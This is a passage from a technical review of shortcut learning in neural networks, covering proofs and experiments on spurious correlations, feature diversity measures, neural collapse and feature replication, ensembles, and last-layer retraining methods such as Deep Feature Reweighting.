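where σ is the sigmoid function. The signal's growth rate acquires a factor that shrinks exponentially with m, for two reasons. Confidently classified majority examples have small gradients, as in gradient starvation. In addition, once w₃ is large, x₃ determines whether a neuron is active, so x₁ and x₂ almost never do.

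The network misclassifies the minority examples, so their gradients stay large, and these gradients favour the signal over the shortcut. The proof therefore needs the minority to be very small. During the third phase m reaches about log log d, and by then the majority's pull on the shortcut has fallen to about 1/log d. The minority's opposing pull is about λ, so the shortcut keeps growing only if λ is smaller than about 1/log d.

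The theorem therefore assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. It also requires the learning rate, network width, batch size and initial weights to lie in certain ranges. Under these conditions, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for some constant C > 0, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority after a number of steps of order (log d)/η or slightly fewer. Without the shortcut, a network of this kind can learn XOR from d times a power of log d examples, and the theorem covers training runs of about that size. The shortcut therefore prevents the network from learning a rule that it would otherwise have enough data to learn.

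The result describes the network at a particular point in training and does not rule out later recovery. It also requires the minority's share of the data to shrink to zero as the number of inputs grows, whereas the minority makes up about 5% of the training images in Waterbirds. Only the third phase depends on this condition, so the proof that the network learns the shortcut first also holds when λ is constant.

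### A constant share of minority examples

For constant λ, the evidence that the network eventually learns the rule comes from simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks of 10 neurons on inputs with d = 100. When λ was large enough, the shortcut weights grew exponentially and then shrank, and around step 500 several neurons developed large signal parts. A wider network eventually reached perfect accuracy on both groups. Its neurons with large signal parts had small shortcut weights, and vice versa, so the network had divided into two subnetworks. More neurons joined the signal subnetwork when λ was larger, but the shortcut subnetwork never disappeared.

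To estimate how long the change takes, they analyse an idealised neuron. Let s be the size of its signal part and u the size of its shortcut weight, and suppose that its output weight also has size u. Time τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The majority margin is u(s + u), the minority margin is u(s − u), and

ds/dτ = u² · [(1 − λ)σ(−u(s + u)) + λσ(−u(s − u))] · s

du/dτ = u · [(1 − λ)σ(−u(s + u)) − λσ(−u(s − u))]

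All examples strengthen the signal, but majority examples also strengthen the shortcut, while minority examples weaken it. When s is negligible, the two groups' effects on the shortcut cancel at u² = log((1 − λ)/λ), which is the log-odds that the shortcut is right. The neuron's confidence then matches the shortcut's accuracy.

The signal keeps growing at this point because both groups still strengthen it. Each contributes λ(1 − λ), which gives the growth rate

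R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

Starting from a small value s₀, the signal catches up with the shortcut at

τ* = log(√(log((1 − λ)/λ)) / s₀) / R

For λ = 0.1, the log-odds are log 9 = 2.197, so the shortcut settles at a size of 1.48. The growth rate is 0.18 × 2.197 = 0.396. A signal that starts at 0.01 has to grow by a factor of 148, which takes log(148)/0.396 = 12.6 time units. The calculation for smaller minorities goes the same way:

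| Minority share λ | Shortcut size at equilibrium | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ* | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 12.6 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.0910 | 59.0 | 1,180 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.0138 | 404 | 8,070 |

Making the minority ten times smaller multiplies the wait by about five, and making it ten times smaller again multiplies the wait by about seven. The starting value matters much less. When λ = 0.1, a signal that starts ten times smaller takes only 5.8 time units longer.

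The formula leaves out the time the shortcut needs to reach equilibrium and the effect of the growing signal on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that the second omission changes the crossing time by at most a constant independent of s₀. A larger concern is that the idealised neuron carries both the signal and the shortcut, whereas in the simulations different neurons carry them. The calculation therefore explains why a small minority delays the rule, but not why the network divides. A theory of many neurons with constant λ is still missing.

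Longer training may not help in every setting. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proves that simplicity bias can become extreme as the training loss approaches zero. For XOR-like data, the proof assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way, and experiments support this assumption.

### Varying the complexity of the shortcut

The theorem compares one shortcut with one rule, so it cannot show what happens as the shortcut becomes more complex. Qiu and colleagues had already tested this experimentally. In their data, the label is a function of one set of ±1 inputs and the shortcut is a function of another set. Both functions are parities in one version of the data and staircases in the other. A parity of degree k is the product of k inputs, so a single input has degree 1 and XOR has degree 2. A staircase is the sign of a sum such as x₁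 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, so the difficulty of learning it grows much more slowly with degree than it does for a parity.

Qiu and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on fresh examples and counted the epochs until its predictions matched the true rule on 97.5% of balanced data (a correlation of 0.95). Simpler shortcuts delayed learning the rule more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the rule caused some delay. The delay changed little with how often the shortcut agreed with the label until agreement reached about 80%, and then rose sharply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the rule perfectly.

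Their theory gives reasons for these results, though it treats each stage of training separately and does not follow the whole process. For a shortcut of degree s, a rule of degree c and n inputs in all, the initial gradient that singles out the shortcut's inputs is larger than the one for the rule's inputs by a factor of order

(2q − 1) · n^((c − s)/2)

where q is the probability that shortcut and label agree. In their main parity experiment, with degrees 4 and 10, this factor grows as n³. Extending the formula to degrees 1 and 2 gives √n, the same order as the head start in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof.

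Once part of the network predicts as well as the shortcut allows, the gradient for the rule in the rest of the network is multiplied by 4q(1 − q), where q is the agreement rate. This factor is 0.96 at 60% agreement, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. The idealised neuron gives the same factor, since its gradient term falls from ½ to 2λ(1 − λ). The slow period begins sooner when the shortcut is simpler, because the network reaches this stage earlier.

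Learning separated into a shortcut phase and a rule phase with parities, but with staircases the network learned both at once. This matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which trains a first network briefly, treats the examples that network gets wrong as the minority, and gives them more weight in a second round. Qiu and colleagues tested such methods on a difficult staircase task and on pairs of photographs, where the label depended on whether one photograph showed a cat or a dog and the shortcut was whether the other showed a truck or a car. They scored each guess at the minority by dividing the number of examples it shared with the true minority by the number in either set. The score stayed below 0.5, and the second round did not improve worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the initial training must last at least through their first two phases, because before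 then the network's mistakes need not match the minority.

Qiu and colleagues also found the two subnetworks that later appeared in the XOR simulations. In both Boolean tasks, almost every neuron that had specialised in the shortcut continued to do so, while other neurons gradually learned the rule. For image networks, they fitted one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, then compared which neurons had large weights in each. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons had large weights for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in common. On CelebA, the corresponding numbers were 149 and 134, with 12 in common. The overlap is small, but this evidence is weaker than the Boolean evidence because a neuron with a large weight for the bird may also respond to the background. The layer that predicts the background may give that neuron a small weight if other neurons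 encode the same information more clearly.

In Qiu and colleagues' idealised analysis, the shortcut persists for the same reason as in the linear example. The training loss is lowest when the shortcut still contributes at least half the log-odds that the shortcut is right, however confident the network becomes in the true rule. This minimum is 1.10 at q = 0.9 but only 0.20 at q = 0.6, and in the experiments at q = 0.6 the shortcut did fade from the features.

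Relative complexity also changes when the shortcut stays the same and the true rule becomes harder. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) used the synthetic dataset Windmill, whose true class boundary can be made more or less complex. Models of a fixed size relied more on the shortcut as the boundary became more complex, and larger models relied on it less.

### When the shortcut itself is non-linear

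LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers only a linear shortcut, and no comparable proof covers the whole of training with a non-linear one. Qiu and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence for that case, because their parities and staircases are non-linear in the input. The same pattern appeared when they placed an easier picture, which served as the shortcut, next to a photograph of a truck or car. In order of increasing difficulty, the shortcuts were handwritten zeros and ones, handwritten sevens and nines, and pictures of dresses and coats. The harder the shortcut, the less it reduced the network's final performance. Networks pretrained on a large image collection were less affected by the shortcuts at every level of difficulty, so results for networks trained from scratch may overstate the problem for pretrained ones.

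Shah and colleagues found a more extreme effect. They built data in which the classes alternate across five intervals of one input and seven intervals of every other input. Each input alone predicts the label perfectly, but a classifier needs four cut-offs to use the first input and six to use any of the others. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the five-interval input. Networks can therefore rely entirely on a non-linear shortcut if it is simpler than the alternatives and no minority of examples contradicts it.

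Experiments with imperfect shortcuts give less uniform results. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one strong feature that was always right. Each feature was a string of bits, and its prediction was the parity of an unknown half of those bits. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time, so a network needs the strong feature to do well. With 8,000 training examples, both a fully connected network and a transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly. But when the weak features had four or six bits, neither network learned to use a strong feature of ten or more bits.

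When the weak features had two bits, the networks handled strong features of up to twelve bits. Half of two bits is one bit, so these weak features were linear shortcuts, and they did less harm than the non-linear ones. That seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, but longer weak features also add bits to the input, which may make the strong feature harder to find and the examples easier to memorise. The experiment does not separate these effects.

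More data often helped. In a test with two features, both kinds of network always learned to use the better one when given at least 80,000 examples. With unlimited fresh examples of the six-feature data, the fully connected network improved throughout, while the transformer often did worse than on 8,000 examples. The two networks also differed in size, regularisation and learning rate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

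The choice of optimiser affects the outcome. Paren used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with SGD in a three-layer network trained on Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data. The network trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple shortcut. The one trained with Adam reached higher test accuracy, and its features contained more information about the rule and less about the shortcut. The shortcut may therefore delay learning of the rule less under the optimisers that most developers use than a theorem about SGD implies.

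Networks' preference for shortcuts that are easy to extract but predict the label less well also depends on the network's architecture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that this preference was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger with a non-linear activation function than with a linear one.

### Learning features unrelated to the label

Non-linear neurons can also learn features that have no correlation with the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Feature Contamination*. In their data, core features predict the label perfectly, and background features are independent of both the label and the core features. Each background feature has a strength between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 at test time, while the core features stay the same.

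The mechanism depends on which examples activate a neuron, because an example affects a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it. During training, a large share of the neurons each come to respond almost only to one class, so almost all of their updates come from that class. Suppose a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes, which are equally common. In a linear neuron, the two classes contribute +0.25 and −0.25 to the weight on that feature, which cancel. If a ReLU neuron is active on 95% of one class and 5% of the other, regardless of the background, the sum is 0.2375 − 0.0125 = 0.225. The weight on the background therefore keeps growing, although the background gives no information about the label.

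This does no harm until the background changes. Suppose the core features and the background each contribute 1 to a neuron's input in training. If the background's contribution changes to −1, the input falls to 0 and the neuron outputs 0, so the core features no longer contribute either. Zhang and colleagues prove that the network's loss approaches zero on the training distribution but stays large on the shifted one. With linear neurons, the background weights remain negligible. The proof keeps the output weights fixed. In simulations, the effect also appeared with other activation functions and optimisers.

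Checking for correlation between background and label would not reveal this problem, and balancing the groups further would not remove it. Single neurons here also mix core and background features, whereas the Boolean experiments produced separate subnetworks. A likely reason is that the Boolean noise inputs average zero, so a neuron active mostly on one class accumulates little weight on them, while Zhang and colleagues' background features have a positive average.

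Evidence from large networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the features of image models with the same architecture, such as CLIP, which holds up well under distribution shift. A linear classifier on the copied features did about as well as one on the originals when the test images came from the training distribution. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the original models, and they did worse still on iWildCam. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because any in the original features would affect both the originals and the copies.

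That argument does not rule out spurious correlations, because a new network might reproduce CLIP's features by using backgrounds that accompany those features in the training images but not elsewhere. Two other observations fit feature contamination more specifically. Neurons in the copied networks responded strongly to a few classes and hardly at all to most others, as the theory requires. When the researchers surrounded CIFAR-10 photographs with red pixels unrelated to the label, visualisations of the trained network's features also showed clear differences in colour.

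Restricting updates to the directions in the network's weights that belong to the core features could prevent contamination, but nobody has a general way to find those directions. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps because the network then encodes the background in a linear form that interferes less with the core features. They offer preliminary experiments as support, but no proof.

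## How learned features come to repeat one another

ResNet-50, a standard image network, passes 2,048 features to its final classifier. A network that sorts waterbirds from landbirds could use them to detect beaks, feet, feathers and scenery, but ERM trains features only to lower the training loss. Once the network classifies most pictures by a large margin from the background, adding a beak detector lowers the loss very little, and the loss does not penalise extra copies of the background detector.

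### Measuring how much features repeat

The Vendi Score expresses diversity as an effective number of different items. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where a common measure of diversity is the exponential of the entropy of the species distribution. To score n features, a researcher records each feature's values on a sample of inputs and chooses a function that gives the similarity of any two features, with 1 for a feature and itself. The similarities fill an n × n matrix. For suitable similarity functions, dividing this matrix by n gives eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ that are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore stand in for probabilities:

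Vendi Score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is n when all n items are orthogonal and 1 when they are identical, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains. Computing it takes time proportional to n³, which is manageable for 2,048 features but not for a million images.

If two features have a similarity of 0.9, their similarity matrix divided by two has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05. The entropy of these eigenvalues is 0.199, which gives a score of exp(0.199) = 1.22 out of a possible 2. The second feature adds about a fifth as much to the score as a completely dissimilar feature would.

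Effective rank applies the same formula to the singular values of a matrix, which measure its strength in different directions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, square the singular values, divide each square by the sum of the squares, and take the exponential of the resulting distribution's entropy. A matrix that projects onto k dimensions has an effective rank of k. For a table of features scaled to unit length, effective rank equals the Vendi Score with inner products as similarities. Researchers also compute effective rank for weight matrices, where it describes the layer and not the features directly.

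Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks. Let X and Y hold their features for the same examples, one row per example, with each column's average subtracted. XXᵀ then contains the inner product of every pair of examples in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the networks arrange the examples in the same way, even if they store the information in different coordinates. It does not count the repeated features within either network.

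A weak but useful signal can have little effect on any of the three measures. For example, suppose a is the background and b is the bird, each independently +1 or −1, and a network's two features are a + 0.1b and a − 0.1b. Their similarity is 0.98, so the Vendi Score and the effective rank are both about 1.06. But a linear head can recover the bird perfectly by subtracting one feature from the other, which gives 0.2b. If both features of a second network equal a, the CKA between the two networks is above 0.9999, even though only the first network encodes the bird.

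Diversity alone does not show that features are useful. Independent random features are nearly orthogonal, so a network that has learned nothing can have an almost maximal Vendi Score. Measures based on inner products also miss non-linear repetition. If z is equally likely to be positive or negative at any given size, z and z² have no linear correlation, so after centring they count as two fully different features, although the second is a function of the first. CKA also has a weakness as a training target. Yunis succeeded in training language models to have low CKA with earlier ones, but the gradients of the models' prediction losses remained similar, which suggests that the models had changed their internal coordinates more than their behaviour.

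### Collapse towards the class means

The most extreme form of repetition is neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of all training examples in a class converge towards the class's average. If the collapse were complete, K classes would leave only K points. Their deviations from the overall average add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 directions. With two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, all 2,048 features would vary along a single direction, and every training picture of a waterbird would have the same features, whatever its background.

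Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether this happens on benchmarks with spurious correlations. They used the measure

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Σ_W is the covariance of features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, † marks the pseudo-inverse and tr adds up the diagonal. If two classes have averages at −1 and +1 along a line, and the variance within each class along that line is s², then NC₁ = s²/2. Collapse drives it to zero.

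In experiments with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and with the language model BERT on two text datasets, NC₁ fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other, whereas earlier work had found that collapse affects training examples but not new ones.

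This is good evidence that collapse is incomplete under ordinary training, but the measurements may understate how far the features reaching the head have collapsed. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 features per image for ResNet-50, which matches 2,048 channels at 49 positions in the image. The head normally receives each channel's average over those positions, and averaging may remove some of the variation within a class.

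The pseudo-inverse discards every direction in which the class averages do not differ, so with two classes NC₁ measures variation only along the line through the two averages. Even if NC₁ were zero, features could vary with the background, or with the shape of the bird, at right angles to that line.

### Why neurons move in the same directions

Features can also become similar without collapsing, because gradient descent pushes many neurons the same way. Suppose the last layer of the featuriser is linear, so that Φⱼ(x) = uⱼ·h(x), where h(x) is the output of the layer before and uⱼ holds neuron j's weights. With two classes and the logistic loss, one step of gradient descent changes these weights by

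Δuⱼ = η · wⱼ · g, where g = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) · yᵢ · h(xᵢ)

The vector g is the same for every neuron, and neurons differ only in wⱼ, their weight in the head, which sets how far they move and whether they move along g or against it. If g points mainly towards the background, all the neurons become background detectors of different strengths. With K classes, there are at most K − 1 shared directions at each step, the same number as in neural collapse.

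ReLU neurons can differ more from one another because each one's update averages only over the examples that activate it, but neurons that respond to similar examples still receive similar updates. Random initial weights make the features differ at first. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually removes these differences unless the loss maintains them.

Yunis measured the result in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. The effective rank of nearly all the weight matrices fell during training, as the largest singular values outgrew the rest. The networks performed almost as well after Yunis removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer's. Stronger weight decay reduced the rank further. This fits a simple account in which training keeps only the few directions that reduce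 the loss most, because weight decay penalises the sum of the squared singular values.

Low rank is harmful when the few directions that remain encode a shortcut, but it is not a defect in itself. Moderate weight decay often improved performance on validation data. Networks trained on random labels ended with higher-rank inner layers than networks trained on true labels, apparently because memorising unrelated labels requires more directions than learning a shared pattern.

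Morwani and colleagues prove an extreme version for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Given the label, the inputs are independent. A single cut-off on input x₁ separates the classes, leaving a gap of γ on either side of zero, while the other inputs need more than one cut-off. If training converges under certain technical conditions, every neuron ends up computing a multiple of either

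max(0, 1 + γx₁) or max(0, 1 − γx₁)

An infinitely wide layer therefore produces only two distinct features, and both depend on x₁ alone, even if many other inputs each predict the label perfectly. This theorem describes the end of training, whereas Shah and colleagues proved that the simple input gains an early lead.

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 features of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. They identified the main directions in its first-layer weights, then mixed pairs of examples by taking the part along those directions from the first example and the rest from the second. With only three directions on Waterbirds, the network's predictions matched the first example's label 91.5% of the time, close to its 91.9% accuracy on unmixed examples. The predictions matched the second example's label 62.5% of the time. With ten directions on a task with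 ten classes of photograph, predictions matched the first example's label 75.9% of the time, compared with 79.5% accuracy without mixing.

These figures describe only the part of the pretrained features that the new network used. When the researchers deleted the main directions and trained another network on what remained, it also reached high accuracy, so the pretrained features held plenty of information about the label outside those directions.

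A network can also depend on only a few directions when its weights have a high effective rank. With a different scale of initial weights, training barely changes the weights, and their effective rank stays high. Morwani and colleagues found six directions that almost fully determined such a network's predictions on Waterbirds. They had to search for these directions with a separate optimisation, because they could not identify them from the weights.

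### Copies of the simple feature

The results so far don't show whether a network with repetitive features has failed to learn the core feature or has learned it but encoded it less often. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) argue for the second possibility in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Their feature replication hypothesis is that a network learns both simple and complex features but makes many more copies of the simple ones.

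Researchers trained a small convolutional network to tell the digits 1 and 5 apart. Most of the 1s were in shades of red and most of the 5s in shades of green, but shape predicted the label better than colour did. Of the 32 features in the last layer, 26 had a correlation above 0.9 with colour and 4 had a correlation above 0.9 with shape. The network got 99.9% of examples right when colours followed the training pattern and 59.1% when colours were random.

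If the copies were exact and colour were unrelated to shape, the Vendi Score of these 30 features would be only 1.48, because the eigenvalues would be 26/30 and 4/30. Real copies are less exact, and with so few shape features, the count depends on the threshold. The ratio of 26 colour features to 4 shape features is still striking, given that shape is the better predictor in this task.

Copies of a feature need not change a network's output, but they affect how gradient descent trains the head. Each copy's weight receives the same update, so d copies together gain influence d times as fast as a single feature, just as one feature would if it were √d times as large. The shortcut in the linear example, which was four times as large as the core feature, is therefore equivalent to 16 copies of a shortcut the same size as the core feature.

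The max-margin classifier also relies more on repeated features, as Addepalli and colleagues show with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each equals the label, +1 or −1, plus independent noise between −0.5 and 0.5. Trained on the original inputs, the classifier gives each a weight of 1. If the featuriser supplies d copies of x₁ and one of x₂, each of the d + 1 features gets a weight of 2/(d + 1). With five copies, x₁ has a total weight of 5/3 and x₂ a weight of 1/3. If the sign of x₁ then flips at test time, the average margin is −5/3 + 1/3 = −4/3, and the classifier fails. Without copies, the average margin would be 0.

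The same calculation gives a ratio of 6.5 to 1 for 26 copies of colour and 4 of shape. The trained network was less lopsided, with an output correlation of 0.81 with the colour features and 0.61 with the shape features. Real features differ in size and noise, and training stops long before the head reaches the max-margin solution. Replication explains why a head can neglect a core feature that the featuriser has learned, but it does not predict the exact balance.

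### Information in weak directions

A network can therefore have repetitive features and still contain a readable core feature. Effective rank and the Vendi Score describe how a network's variation is spread over directions, while a probe tests whether the information is present in any of them. In the example with a + 0.1b and a − 0.1b, the bird accounts for only 1% of the variance but remains perfectly readable. Readability depends on how strong the signal is compared with the noise in the same direction, which none of these measures estimates. Because the core feature can remain readable, retraining the last layer can sometimes recover it from a network that had not been using it.

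It also seems normal for networks to encode complex features weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks represent simple features more prominently and complex ones more sparsely. A researcher who looks only at the directions of greatest variance will therefore tend to miss the complex features.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, found a great deal of structure within classes in a network trained to predict blond hair on CelebA. There would be none if training examples had fully collapsed to their class averages. They grouped the network's last-layer features with k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by distance, without using labels. They then measured purity, the share of images that match the most common value in their cluster.

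| Number of clusters | Purity by hair colour | Purity by gender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| 16 | 97.0% | 97.8% |

The clusters followed gender slightly more closely than hair colour, although the network never saw a gender label. The small gap understates how strongly the clusters followed gender. Only about 15% of the training images show blond hair, so a single cluster containing every image would have a purity of about 85% by hair colour. Gender is much more evenly split, and many people without blond hair are women, so clusters based on hair colour alone could not be nearly as pure by gender.

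Earlier work had shown that groups separate early in training, and Le and colleagues found that they are still separate at the end. However, some of this separation may come from the network's pretraining on a large image collection. The clusters also show only that the spurious attribute remains visible in the features, not how much the head relies on it.

### Diversity and accuracy over a training run

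In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked feature diversity over 1,000 epochs of ERM on ColoredMNIST. Every five epochs, they computed the Vendi Score of the last-layer features on a small random sample of training data. They also froze the featuriser and trained a new head on it with V-REx, a method that encourages equal losses across environments. This head's OOD accuracy indicates how useful the features are to a classifier that tries to avoid colour.

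At the start, the random features had an almost maximal Vendi Score. Early in training, diversity and OOD accuracy briefly rose together, then both declined. This pattern held across three random seeds and in the version of the task where shape predicts the label better than colour. In a separate experiment with the original task, Leng and colleagues stopped ERM after 150 epochs because longer training severely reduced OOD accuracy.

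They also counted the features that had a strong linear correlation with shape or with colour. Both counts rose at first and soon levelled off, but the features within each group continued to become more alike. This agrees with the replication hypothesis and adds a detail to it. Shape features also became more similar to one another, so the network was not simply replacing them with colour features.

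Diversity and accuracy decline together, but other changes during training could cause both declines. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are wrong, so after the first epochs the network can lower its loss further only by memorising individual images. Memorisation could reduce OOD accuracy on its own, but it is less likely to have reduced diversity, because random labels led to higher-rank weights in Yunis's experiments. The runs also used weight decay, which could reduce diversity but would not necessarily harm accuracy. Repeating the runs with clean labels and without weight decay would show how much each contributes.

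Even then, two explanations would remain. Repetition itself may make it harder to train a good head, or the featuriser may lose information about shape while its remaining features grow more alike. To separate them, a researcher could add copies of the colour features to the features from the best epoch. This would lower the Vendi Score without removing any information, so a fall in OOD accuracy would show that repetition alone does harm. The researcher could also rescale the features from a late epoch so that all directions have equal variance. If accuracy did not recover, lost or noisy information would be the more likely cause.

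Training with a penalty on similar features, as in Leng and colleagues' method DOREEN, raises feature diversity and out-of-distribution accuracy. It is a weaker test of this question, though, because the penalty can also change which properties the network learns.

### One wide network or several narrow ones

Widening a network should reduce repetition among its features if the cause is too few neurons. If the cause is the training process, the extra neurons may only hold more copies of the same features, and training several networks separately may work better.

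Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained several networks that differed only in their random seed and performed about equally well. They then concatenated the networks' features and compared them with the features of a single network of the same total size. The concatenated features added little on the training distribution but did substantially better than the single network on new tasks and distributions.

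The separate runs must therefore have learned different things. Zhang and Bottou call the joined features redundant, by which they mean extra ways of predicting the same training labels, such as a beak detector alongside a detector of webbed feet, rather than copies of one feature. Once one of these detectors suffices, nothing in a single run favours learning the others. A network can thus have too many copies of one feature and too few alternatives to it, such as fifty copies of the background detector and no spare way to recognise the bird.

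Yunis repeated the comparison with networks trained on small versions of ImageNet photographs, using a linear probe on the frozen features to classify the 100 categories of another dataset, CIFAR-100. An ensemble of ten networks with about 11 million parameters each, trained from different random seeds, reached an accuracy of 0.298. A single network four times as wide, with 181 million parameters, reached 0.251. The ensemble was more accurate with about 40% fewer parameters in total.

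Some of the gain may come from giving the probe more features rather than from their diversity. Ten networks of standard width supply two and a half times as many features as one network four times as wide, if the probe reads the same layer in both. Zhang and Bottou compared their ensemble with a network of the same total size, which makes it less likely that size alone explains the advantage.

The result appears in language models as well as image classifiers. Yunis trained language models on simple stories and tested them on encyclopaedia articles written in simple English. Averaging the predictions of six small models gave better results on the articles than using one model three times as wide, but slightly worse results on new stories like those in the training data.

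Changing the random seed helps only to the extent that the network learns different features. Leng and colleagues joined two ERM networks trained on ColoredMNIST and got better OOD accuracy than from one, but the diversity of the joined features still fell during training. Shah and colleagues found that averaging several networks did not help on MNIST-CIFAR, because every network relied on the digit. In Yunis's image experiment, by contrast, separate runs differed enough to be useful, and penalising CKA similarity between them raised the probe's accuracy further, to 0.357.

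## What a new linear classifier can recover from the learned features

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in front of a forest may need only a new linear classifier. Training one takes little compute because it amounts to logistic regression on the frozen features.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

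1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, including the shortcut.
2. Freeze the featuriser and discard the head.
3. From a held-out set with group labels, take every example of the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others. The shortcut does not predict the label in this balanced set.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen features of the balanced set, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that drives many of them to zero.
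5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the ten heads.

The balanced sets can be very small. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so each draw contains 728 images, while ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. Without a penalty, a head with that many weights could fit the 728 labels in infinitely many ways.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with plain ERM and with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains the whole network to lower the loss of the worst group and needs group labels for the entire training set. Two of their datasets are text. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether the comment mentions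 a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On every dataset, DFR either beat group DRO or came within three points of it. Average accuracy fell by up to five points because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually predicts the correct label.

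In a separate test on Waterbirds, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, without training a new head. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, and from 38.4% to 94.0% for a network that had seen no mismatched pictures in training. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the shortcut had only slightly reduced the other two networks' ability to recognise birds.

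### Better features or better weights

Group DRO's large advantage over ERM could come from better features or from a better head. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two by using DFR to fit new heads to networks trained by each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO before DFR, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. Across six datasets, none of the group-robustness methods they tried beat ERM by more than one or two points after DFR. DFR also didn't improve the best group DRO networks, except on FMoW, where the data for the new head came from the same later years as the test images. Group DRO had apparently learned much the same features as ERM and weighted them better.

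The choice of network mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, and those with higher in-distribution accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. Large ConvNeXt models, a modern type of convolutional network, had the highest worst-group accuracy, with 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

However, nearly all these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the useful features may not have come from ERM on the biased data. A pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new head, compared with 92.9% after training. For one large ConvNeXt model, whose pretraining data included many of the Waterbirds species as classes, training on Waterbirds raised the score only from 94.0% to 94.3%. High scores on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence of what ERM learns when a shortcut is present. Training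 did improve every model's features on CelebA and FMoW.

Cleaner evidence comes from networks trained from scratch on stacked images, with an MNIST zero or one in the top half as the shortcut. The bottom half contained the core feature, which was a harder pair of digits, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. When the shortcut was right in 95% or 99% of training examples, a new linear head could recover the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on it alone. When the shortcut was always right, the original networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new head still recovered the core feature well for the digits and clothes, but much less well for the cars and trucks. These results refine Shah and colleagues' finding that networks do not use the harder half, since the featuriser may still have encoded it.

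### Heads fitted with access to the test domain

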